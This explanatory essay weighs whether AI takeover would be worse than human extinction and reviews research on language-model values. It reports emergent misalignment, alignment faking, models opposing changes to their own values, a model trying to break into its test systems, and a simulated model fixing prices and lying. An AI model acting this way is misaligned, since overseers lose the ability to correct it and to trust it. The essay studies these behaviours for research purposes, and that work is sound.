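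The same is true of the philosopher Hans Jonas's reason for preserving humanity. Jonas held that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, so morality would vanish if we did. But morality would survive if the AI could take responsibility too. An AI successor is therefore some consolation to people who value humanity for a quality that machines could share, but very little to people who are attached to humanity itself.

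If a misaligned AI took over but kept a few thousand humans safe on an island reserve, a strict preservationist would be satisfied and would find this takeover far less bad than a pandemic that killed everyone. Others might want more than biological survival. According to *‘Humanity’*, Frick ends his article by asking what the survival of humanity means but gives no positive answer, and people often use the word "humanity" as if it named "some corporate entity" separate from its members. If humanity includes its institutions and its plans for the future, the islanders might preserve only part of it. But they would still preserve a good deal, since they could have children, tell the old stories and argue about religion.

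Barnett objects that preservationism is speciesist, because it rules out in principle an AI civilisation as valuable as ours. Preservationism can also require large sacrifices from people alive today. A preservationist might delay a cure for ageing by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result.

The charge of speciesism is fair against someone who thinks an AI's joy counts for less because a machine feels it. It is weaker against someone who thinks the AI's joy counts equally but still grieves for humanity, as parents may grieve for their own child without thinking other children less important. But if a takeover and a pandemic both destroy humanity, and only the takeover is followed by billions of happy minds, this person has to give those minds some weight and rank the takeover as less bad. To rank the two as equally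 bad, they would have to think that humanity's survival is nearly the only thing that matters.

### The freedom to govern ourselves

Bales divides disempowerment into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement, and argues that whether powerful AI would cause them depends on the kind of power it has. A basketball coach has power *over* the players, deciding how they train and who plays where, but does not dominate them, because they agreed to this and it serves their careers. Power *to* do things need not leave anyone else worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential while other people become healthier.

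Whether an AI would seek control over civilisation therefore depends heavily on its goals. A system that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever, might find such control very useful, while one that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has no use for it. Bales adds that an AI has a motive to dominate people only within a "Goldilocks zone", in which it is strong enough to control them but weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. Even there it might prefer to trade, because people could fight back with the help of other AIs. A much stronger AI might reshape the world without trying to dominate people, but this would still disenfranchise them.

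Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that disempowerment would be bad even if the AI were kind. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to respect the other's interests. On this view, a dictator who always acts for the good of the people still dominates them. Citizens of a democracy can contest what the government does and, if necessary, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would be unfree even if it never interfered in their lives.

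Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that the same argument would give us reason to hope that God does not exist, since God could also interfere whenever he chose. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that plans to destroy every alien civilisation before any becomes a threat. It would be better to live under an AI that could stop this than under one that could not. Parents also dominate small children, and few people want to end that. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone intervening for the right reasons. This is a good objection to the claim that domination is always bad, but it does little to justify a takeover by a misaligned AI. Luck is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and one that seized power for its own purposes would be much worse.

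None of this yet shows whether takeover is worse than extinction, because extinction would plausibly disenfranchise humanity too, as Bales notes. He allows one exception, in which people leave behind a plan that AIs then carry out. If self-government is simply a good thing that we want to preserve, both disasters destroy it, and a takeover is less bad if survivors still run their own towns.

Takeover could be worse than extinction if domination is a wrong done to each person who lives under it. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to dominate, whereas a population of ten billion living under an AI's rule for a million years, with each person living for 80 years, would amount to more than a hundred trillion dominated lives. But extinction would be better only if domination outweighed everything good in those lives. That is hard to believe, because most people in history could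 not remove their rulers, and many were still glad to be alive.

Anyone who takes this view should also worry about humans who control obedient AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AI could let a small group subjugate everyone else. People ruled by such a group would be no freer than people ruled by a misaligned AI, so human control would not automatically deserve its value of 1.

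### Preventing suffering first

Suffering-focused views give the greatest reason to prefer an empty universe. Some supporters think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others hold that happiness is only the absence of suffering, so creating happy minds achieves nothing in itself. Milder versions give suffering extra weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines *s-risks* (suffering risks) as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Such suffering could arise as a by-product of other goals, through deliberate acts or from natural processes.

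A misaligned AI might cause suffering as a by-product, by building workers that feel pain because pain makes them useful. Researchers call such workers *suffering subroutines*. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since it evolved in animals. Humans also evolved empathy, because they had to live with one another, but an AI with no rivals would have no such reason to care whether its workers suffered.

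The workers might not have much happiness to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, whereas joy leads to play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. Fear might therefore be more useful than joy to an AI that gave its workers fixed jobs, and joy might not be useful at all.

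How much suffering an indifferent AI would create depends on what can suffer. If very simple programs can, it would probably create suffering on an enormous scale, but if a particular kind of self-awareness is required, suffering might be rare. Suffering might also be unnecessary, because a superintelligence, unlike evolution, could design workers from scratch that understand what will damage them and avoid it without feeling anything. Sotala and Gloor show that suffering subroutines are possible, but their argument is little help in estimating how likely they are.

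In the discussion that Neyman began, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics, made the negative estimate of the value of control by misaligned AI. Greenblatt disagreed. He thought that the worst possible experiences might be about five times as bad, per unit of computing, as the best are good, but he saw no strong reason to expect an AI to create them, and he thought accidental suffering would be far milder. He mostly expected an AI's own goals to produce roughly nothing of value, with some chance of something good. Dai was also more worried than Greenblatt about civilisations threatening one another, which could give an AI a motive to create suffering on purpose.

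Their disagreement is partly about facts and partly about weights. Suppose an AI devotes a fraction g of its resources to the best possible lives, and a fraction b to workers that suffer. Let k be how bad the workers' suffering is per unit of resources, compared with how good the best lives are, and let w be the extra weight on suffering. The net value is then proportional to

g − w × b × k

Suppose, with invented figures in the spirit of Greenblatt's reply, that g is 0.01, b is 0.5 and k is 0.001. With no extra weight on suffering (w = 1), the result is 0.0095, so the AI's future is better than an empty universe. It becomes worse than an empty universe once w exceeds 20. But if the AI deliberately creates the worst possible suffering, k is 5, and using 0.2% of its resources this way cancels all the good even with no extra weight on suffering.

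A human future might also contain terrible suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention the 68 billion animals that people slaughtered for food in 2012, and imagine computer games full of conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt. Anyone who thinks that no happiness can outweigh torture may therefore have to prefer an empty universe to a mostly wonderful human civilisation. Most people take this as a reason to reject the view. Its supporters can still oppose a pandemic, though. According to Torres, most people who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed still condemn any way of ending it that causes suffering or cuts lives short. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for ways to prevent enormous suffering without making extinction more likely.

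| View | If everyone dies either way | If the AI spares people | What the ranking assumes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | About equal | Takeover less bad, unless survivors are miserable | People who never exist lose nothing | Neutrality about new lives leads to contradictions or hides real harms |
| Humanity for its own sake | About equal | Takeover less bad, if life under AI counts as humanity's survival | No successor can replace humanity | It favours one species without good reason |
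| Self-government | About equal | Usually less bad, but worse if domination outweighs the good in survivors' lives | People are unfree if a ruler could overrule them at will | Rule by the right kind of agent may be acceptable |
| Suffering-focused | Takeover worse, if the AI creates much suffering | Takeover worse, if the AI creates much suffering | Happiness cannot easily make up for suffering | An empty universe would also beat many good human futures |

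## Would an AI trained on human data keep human values?

In Rohin Shah's toy model, an unaligned AI's values are a random selection from a million possible sets. Real AI systems acquire goals differently. Developers build the leading ones around large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers train them for a job. The future after a takeover could have a substantial value share if much of what people care about survives that training, but if little does, the AI might use the galaxies no better than a paperclip maker would.

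### How a language model gets its goals

In *pretraining*, the first of three training stages, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, web forums and computer code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this takes more than knowing grammar. For example, a model has to be able to multiply to finish a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and hopes for.

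After pretraining, the model can represent loyalty, envy and fairness, and can write characters who act on them. It can also write murderers, swindlers and the killer machines of science fiction. It does not yet seem to have aims of its own. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that a system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to take control and let humanity die out, because very few humans in that position would accept extinction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) estimates a 1–5% chance that pretraining alone causes a catastrophe.

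In the next stage, *preference training*, people or AI models in their place judge the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", from the many that the model can already write. Developers can choose the character's traits. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its model on questions about its identity, including hostile attempts to talk it out of being a helpful assistant.

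But judges can reward only what they notice, and if they prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth, a flattering character scores best. Hubinger adds that the characters available to a model change as it improves. Training favours more modest roles in a weak model because it plays a superintelligence badly. A more capable model can play one well, and that superintelligence might be misaligned and hide its aims.

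In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or running a simulated shop at a profit. An automatic check scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Human values could survive this because the model already has a competent character that can do the tasks. Marks and colleagues compare the process to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of starting over. Developers can also reward good character directly, and *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) suggests that the effects may spread well beyond the situations used in training.

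Most task scores have nothing to do with character, though. Tom Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, lists some drives that training for them might instil: making progress minute by minute, writing well-organised code, avoiding unnecessary work, and disliking being behind schedule. A universe devoted to these drives could contain nothing of value. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that an AI might instead want the high scores themselves. If it seized power for that reason, it might use a galaxy's resources to protect the computer that stores its score.

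The more of this training a model gets, the further its character may drift. This training now uses at least as much computing power as pretraining, according to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*. Hubinger worries most about long-term tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a company, because they reward gathering money and power. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from these tasks at 20–25%, compared with 10–15% from badly chosen characters. An AI trained on such tasks might learn to fake good behaviour to protect its goals. Training that rewards only results would then no longer correct those goals, and they could drift in any direction.

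*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes developing the assistant's character throughout pretraining, because further training can erode values that developers add late.

### Reasons to expect human values to last

Yudkowsky and Soares often use evolution as a warning about AI training. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people use contraception. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), replies that evolution could not have made us want reproductive fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. Evolution had to work through cravings for things like food and sex. A language model has a concept of honesty before anyone trains it to be honest, so training can attach a motive directly to that concept. Carlsmith thinks this makes human-like motives more likely, though not certain.

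Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but a language model writes readable sentences because it was trained on human text. Training could also steer it away from goals that are worthless from a human point of view, even though nearly all possible goals are. Anyone who expects the model's goals to be random has to explain why training shaped its sentences so thoroughly and its goals hardly at all. One possible explanation is that training can check every word the model predicts, but nobody can check a goal directly. Davidson expects AIs to care about things that people would recognise and mostly approve of, because humans and AIs divide the world into similar concepts.

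Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to have familiar human causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. An AI that kept our resentment but not our kindness could be worse than one that only maximises paperclips, which would have no motive to make anyone suffer.

### Reasons to expect them to be lost

An AI could understand human values without holding them. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human training data makes an AI more likely to care about the things people care about, but think this helps very little. A million monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors allowed, than all of Shakespeare, but they still have no realistic chance of doing either. Human data might similarly multiply the chance of good values by an enormous factor and leave it tiny. However, Yudkowsky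 and Soares are considering the chance of a wonderful future, and a much wider range of AI values would lead to a future better than an empty universe.

Training also rewards a value and a substitute for it equally if both produce the same behaviour. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every case that comes up in training but differs elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the task. An AI can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs with only a roughly correct idea of a cat, but small errors in that idea may show in a more extreme task, such as designing the most catlike image possible.

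Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring about safety. An AI that only has to recognise and reject plans to seize power is doing a task like sorting photographs, and a slightly odd idea of honesty might be good enough for that. After a takeover, however, the AI decides what to turn billions of galaxies into, which is more like designing the ultimate cat. Yudkowsky's argument about the fragility of value applies to this second task. He now expects the values of AIs built with current methods to differ from human values by much more than the single missing part he imagined in 2009.

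An AI might also change its goals deliberately. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would fix whatever *it* considered a flaw. If it had something like human curiosity, it might replace that with a more efficient calculation of the value of information. People who reflect often become kinder, but only because reflection strengthens kind impulses they already have.

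This argument is strong if the AI's drives start out alien, but if its character comes from human writing, its standards for judging flaws may come from there too. Hubinger considers what Claude 3 Opus, an AI model that Anthropic released in 2024, would want after ideal reflection. He would probably choose that over what a typical human would want, though he calls it a close call. He worries about later systems that are cleverer than the people checking them. The alignment researcher Jan Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working on "easy mode".

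### An AI that seizes power is not a typical AI

Even if most AIs kept human values, the ones that took over might not. Suppose that 80% of powerful AIs have good values, and that 2% of these would seize power if they could, compared with 40% of the AIs with bad values. Then

P(good values | takeover) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.17

Four in five AIs have good values, but only one in six of those that take over does.

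The drop depends on why AIs seize power. Davidson thinks a takeover mainly requires a failure of *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction. Any AI that cares about long-term results has a reason to want control, whether its values are good or bad. If AIs with good and bad values were equally likely to rebel, the figure above would stay at 80%. Davidson expects AIs with bad values to be somewhat more likely to rebel, which would make a takeover strong evidence against corrigibility and moderate evidence against good values. But corrigibility and good values may well fail together, because takeovers are more common in worlds where training generally works badly.

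Davidson mainly asks whether an AI that seized power would be worse than a person who used AI to do the same. He expects AIs, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AIs for being kind and can watch them much more closely.

However, we know roughly how much people's values vary, but far less about the values of future AIs. This uncertainty can reverse the comparison. Suppose people's values average 0 on a scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs' values average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a normal curve and only those below −2 seize power, the people who seize power average −2.4 and the AIs average −3.6.

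Davidson thinks seizing power depends more on disregard for rules than on bad long-term goals, so he doubts a simple cut-off is quite right. Selection also makes the human case worse, because people willing to take over the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some would be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. A dictator with nothing left to fear might behave better, but could still make terrible mistakes that a superintelligent AI would avoid, for example in handling threats. Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

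Davidson admits that he is extrapolating from AIs that developers trained largely to be helpful, harmless and honest. Future AIs may get most of their training from automatically scored tasks, especially if they do work such as logistics rather than counselling. He thinks such AIs might waste large parts of the future, but would still create a lot of value.

Even if an AI's future would be better than a dictator's, it might not be better than extinction. If the dictator's future had a value share of 0.5, and the AI's were at least as good, takeover would be far less bad than leaving the universe empty. But if the dictator would fill galaxies with victims, the AI's future could be an improvement on that and still be worse than an empty universe.

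### Would a clever enough AI work out what is right?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If intelligence instead led to good values by itself, mistakes in training would matter much less, because a superintelligence would correct them. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) defends the thesis against two objections.

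Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence could question its goals, since people can, and should see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Peter Railton suggests that an AI may need to learn about moral and non-moral matters together, so its moral sense would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world, but it might still not care about ethics, and Bostrom's paperclip maker has almost no reason to reform itself. People do change their goals, but Dung compares an AI's final goal to the drive to breathe or eat, which people do not revise.

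Olle Häggström sets out a different argument. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Two of these assumptions have substantial support among philosophers who study the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

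Dung replies that the link only tells us what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Philosophers who accept the link agree that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say that such a professor is not really making moral judgements. Likewise, if a superintelligence called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they could only say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

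An AI can learn to play a video game very well for a meaningless score, but Dung leaves open whether it would need certain goals to learn the full range of a superintelligence's abilities.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might make an AI behave well. The AI might behave well because doing so serves its other goals, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these are insufficient, or unlikely to arise unless somebody designs for them. An AI strong enough to take over would no longer need to behave well to get what it wants. It would have to be benevolent already, and training on human data might make it so. An AI that had picked up a sincere wish to act well would have a reason to use its intelligence to find out what that involves,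 whereas an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would not.

### How much would have to survive?

An AI with a little kindness towards existing people might spare them and leave them a planet or a galaxy. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, takeover would then be far less bad than a pandemic that killed everyone. But leaving them this much would hardly affect the total value of the far future, so if aliens would otherwise have used the other galaxies well, takeover would still be worse than extinction by that measure.

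In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that cared slightly about humans would do so in the right way. It might edit people to suit its taste before preserving them, just as people who love nature might still remove parasites that cause agony. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or enforce the values of the 2020s for ever. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and most involve an AI that interferes with people. An AI that left the Earth alone would need much less understanding of people.

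An AI might instead have no concern for people but still do something worthwhile. For example, it might kill everyone, but its many copies might enjoy making discoveries and keeping one another company. That would be better than an empty universe, though perhaps no better than what others would have done with the space.

An AI with broadly human goals would want roughly the future that thoughtful people want, but it might still seize power. Carlsmith notes that, under the classic argument for AI risk, even an AI that perfectly shares our ideal long-term goals would take over, because it could pursue them more reliably if it were in charge. Such an AI would probably let people live, but they would lose the freedom to govern themselves.

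The value shares in this table are invented.

| What the AI keeps | Value share | If the universe would otherwise stay empty | If others would achieve 0.1 on average | For people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing human | 0 | About equal | Takeover worse | About equal, if everyone dies |
| A little kindness to people | Almost 0 | Takeover very slightly less bad | Takeover worse | Takeover less bad, if the kindness takes a good form |
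| Some worthwhile activity | 0.05 | Takeover less bad | Takeover worse | About equal, if everyone dies |
| Broadly human goals | 0.9 | Takeover much less bad | Takeover much less bad | Takeover less bad |

Suppose that, after allowing for the selection effect, an AI that takes over has a 5% chance of having broadly human goals and a 30% chance of doing something worthwhile without them. The expected value share is then

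m = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.06

The 5% chance of broadly human goals contributes three times as much to m as the 30% chance. If others would achieve 0.1 on average, takeover is worse than ordinary extinction. But if the chance of broadly human goals is 10%, m rises to 0.105 and takeover is slightly less bad than ordinary extinction.

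## What experiments on language models show about their values

No AI has taken over the world, so researchers have to study existing language models. In some of the most useful experiments, they deliberately damage a model and then examine what its character has become.

### Models that turn into villains

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes argued for enslaving humans, and it gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

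Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training a model on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also causes it. They asked each model 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. An AI grader counted answers that showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, when asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

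Reinforcement learning could do the same damage. The researchers trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, using only a score for each answer, with wrong answers scoring higher. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspect the model already had some representation of general malice that was easy to bring out. In their written reasoning, some of the damaged models mentioned being "AntiGPT" or having a "bad boy persona".

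The researchers found that representation using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after the bad training and turned each one up in the original model. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and turning it down in the models that had received the bad training made their answers less malicious. Several of the other features with strong effects track sarcasm.

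Marks and colleagues explain this as the model inferring what sort of character it is supposed to be. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a model on such programs makes it more likely to take on a malicious character. If the request openly asks for insecure code, supplying it isn't a sign of malice, and models trained on requests like that do not become broadly misaligned.

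The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test questions, compared with less than 0.5% after harmless training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

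Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activates the features responsible, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Most of these features had to do with gaining power and treating ethics as an obstacle, and turning one of them up made a model output "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

A misaligned AI that took over might therefore be more like a human villain than a paperclip maker. That is not obviously better. A ruler who wants worship needs worshippers, so people might survive, but their lives might be miserable. Suppose that nine takeovers in ten have an average value share of 0.06, as in the earlier example, and that the tenth produces a cruel ruler whose future has a value share of −0.3. The average is then

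0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.024

A one-in-ten chance of a moderately cruel ruler removes more than half of the value.

### How much of a villain?

Misaligned models may not simply be imitating villains from human stories. If they were, training them on more of these stories should make them more misaligned. Vetter and colleagues tried this with the web pages they had found, and it did not reliably cause misalignment. Training on questions and answers that an AI wrote from the same pages did, so the format or the AI's phrasing seems to matter as well as the subject.

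The damaged models also give different answers about what they are. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad material. They showed each copy descriptions of a clearly aligned AI and a clearly misaligned one, and asked which it resembled.

| Training material | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries |
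|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All of the models do harm, but half describe themselves as villains and half describe themselves as good. When researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers next to a substitute, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. People could not find out what such an AI would do with the galaxies by asking it.

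Bad training may also damage the model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models play a hundred people and answer moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Its repeated answers to the same question in the same role also became less stable. The conference version of the paper adds that the damaged models' answers differ from those of undamaged models playing toxic characters, so the training does more than make the model play a toxic character.

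Weakened features may also contribute to misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become weaker during the bad training, and that strengthening them again can re-align the model.

Re-alignment is surprisingly easy. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of good code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well. This is reassuring for developers who notice the problem, but it also means neither the model's good character nor its bad one was very firmly fixed.

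These experiments are good evidence that when training goes wrong, models fall back on what they learned from human writing, including the ugly parts. They are much weaker evidence about what an AI with settled goals would want. A model that answers like a villain a third of the time is not carrying out a plan, and an AI would have to stick to its aims through a long and difficult operation to take over the world.

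Even an apparently alien goal may come from a human story. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that any part of the model's training rewarded paperclips. They think it was probably drawing on well-known stories about AI takeover.

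### What do undamaged models prefer?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of ordinary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and required them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

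They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome gets an average score μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as x pulls ahead. If a model's choices were random or contradictory, no set of scores would predict them well.

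The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. The models' preferences also showed up in their answers to some open questions. For example, when the researchers asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

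Some of the preferences were disturbing. For each group of people, the researchers fitted a curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b

where N is the number of lives and U is the score. Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate. If both groups have the same a, but the b of one is higher by 2.3 × a, then one life in that group counts for as much as ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny having such a ranking if somebody asked directly.

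For the far future, the bias between nationalities matters less than one might think. An AI that cared ten times as much about Japanese people as about Americans, but wanted both to do well, could still create a far better future than an empty universe. Self-regard is more worrying, since an AI in charge could make as many copies of itself as it liked. The shape of the curve matters too. Going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds no more to the score than going from 10 to 100. If an AI really cared about lives in this way, it would see little point in filling a second galaxy with happy people once it had filled the first. (The experiment did not ask about galaxies, so this stretches the curve a long way.)

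Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which AI gained power by force, though a few capable ones were exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which could motivate a takeover even though the first preference is a reason against one.

### Are these preferences real?

Critics have questioned the wording of the questions. The researchers told the models that the options were observations about the world, and asked which implied state of the world they preferred. If you hear that doctors saved a thousand people in some country, you might infer an epidemic there and hope the news is false. One critic reworded the question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the original researchers has said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models can reason before they answer.

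*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also found that models rank countries differently depending on the context in which they are deployed. This makes it hard to say which ranking an AI would keep once people were no longer deploying it.

A model's preferences may not affect its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic method with seven newer models and again found orderly preferences, with scores that predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. But when the researchers tested behaviour, the preferences failed to act as incentives, much as someone may say in a survey that they would rather help cats than dogs and then work no harder for the cats. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences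 matched the models' behaviour considerably better than the preferences the models stated.

Still, some preferences affect what a model writes even when nobody asks for its opinion. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user's message says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a harmless maths problem if a coin lands heads, and a request to help with a mass poisoning if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it liked better, whereas the same model before its assistant training was typically close to even.

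These studies suggest that language models have fairly orderly preferences and that training has made some of those preferences decent, but nobody has shown that a model would devote large resources to satisfying them.

### What models value at work

Questionnaires put models in artificial situations, so Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied real conversations. They took 700,000 that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for some judgement rather than mainly facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and name the values that guided each answer, which produced a list of 3,307 values. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels in a sample.

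The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), followed by clarity and thoroughness. Claude tended to state ethical values explicitly when it disagreed with a user. It strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations, typically when people wanted something harmful or unethical, and it then appealed to principles such as preventing harm. Values like "dominance" and "amorality" also appeared, but most occurred in about one conversation in 10,000, and the researchers suspected that users had tricked the model into expressing them.

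This is encouraging about Claude as an assistant, but it is harder to say what it implies about a future controlled by an AI with these values. The most common ones, helpfulness and professionalism, require someone to help or work for. If such an AI took over and killed everyone, those values would lose their purpose. If it kept people alive in order to help them, the future could be pleasant or stifling, depending on what it counted as help. Most of the listed values concern how to do a job well, which is compatible with almost any use of a galaxy's resources.

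Claude also adapts to the person it is talking to. In about a fifth of the conversations where it supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user. An AI that had taken over would have no user to adapt to, and it is unclear which of its values would remain. The method may also overcount helpfulness, because Claude models did the labelling and Anthropic trains them to value it.

The researchers compared Claude's values with those of its users, who most often expressed authenticity, efficiency and clarity. But the researchers counted users' values only when users stated them outright, and inferred Claude's from its choices. A better comparison would ask people and models the same questions, and use human answers that were unpublished when the models were trained, so that the models couldn't be repeating survey results. Even in that comparison, a perfect match might show only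 that a model knows what people value.

### Misbehaviour and tests

When current models misbehave, they often seem to be trying to finish a task by any means they can find, rather than to cause harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models sometimes try to cheat in tests of their abilities. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made a computer-security task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the systems that ran the test. It did no damage. AISI treats its count of attempts to cheat as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some.

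The model's behaviour fits a drive to complete tasks rather than a wish to hurt anyone. Davidson expects training on automatically scored tasks to instil similar drives. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a company's profits, and a similar drive may explain why it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. If an AI with such drives took over, it might not want to be cruel, but it might also have no reason to want happy people to exist.

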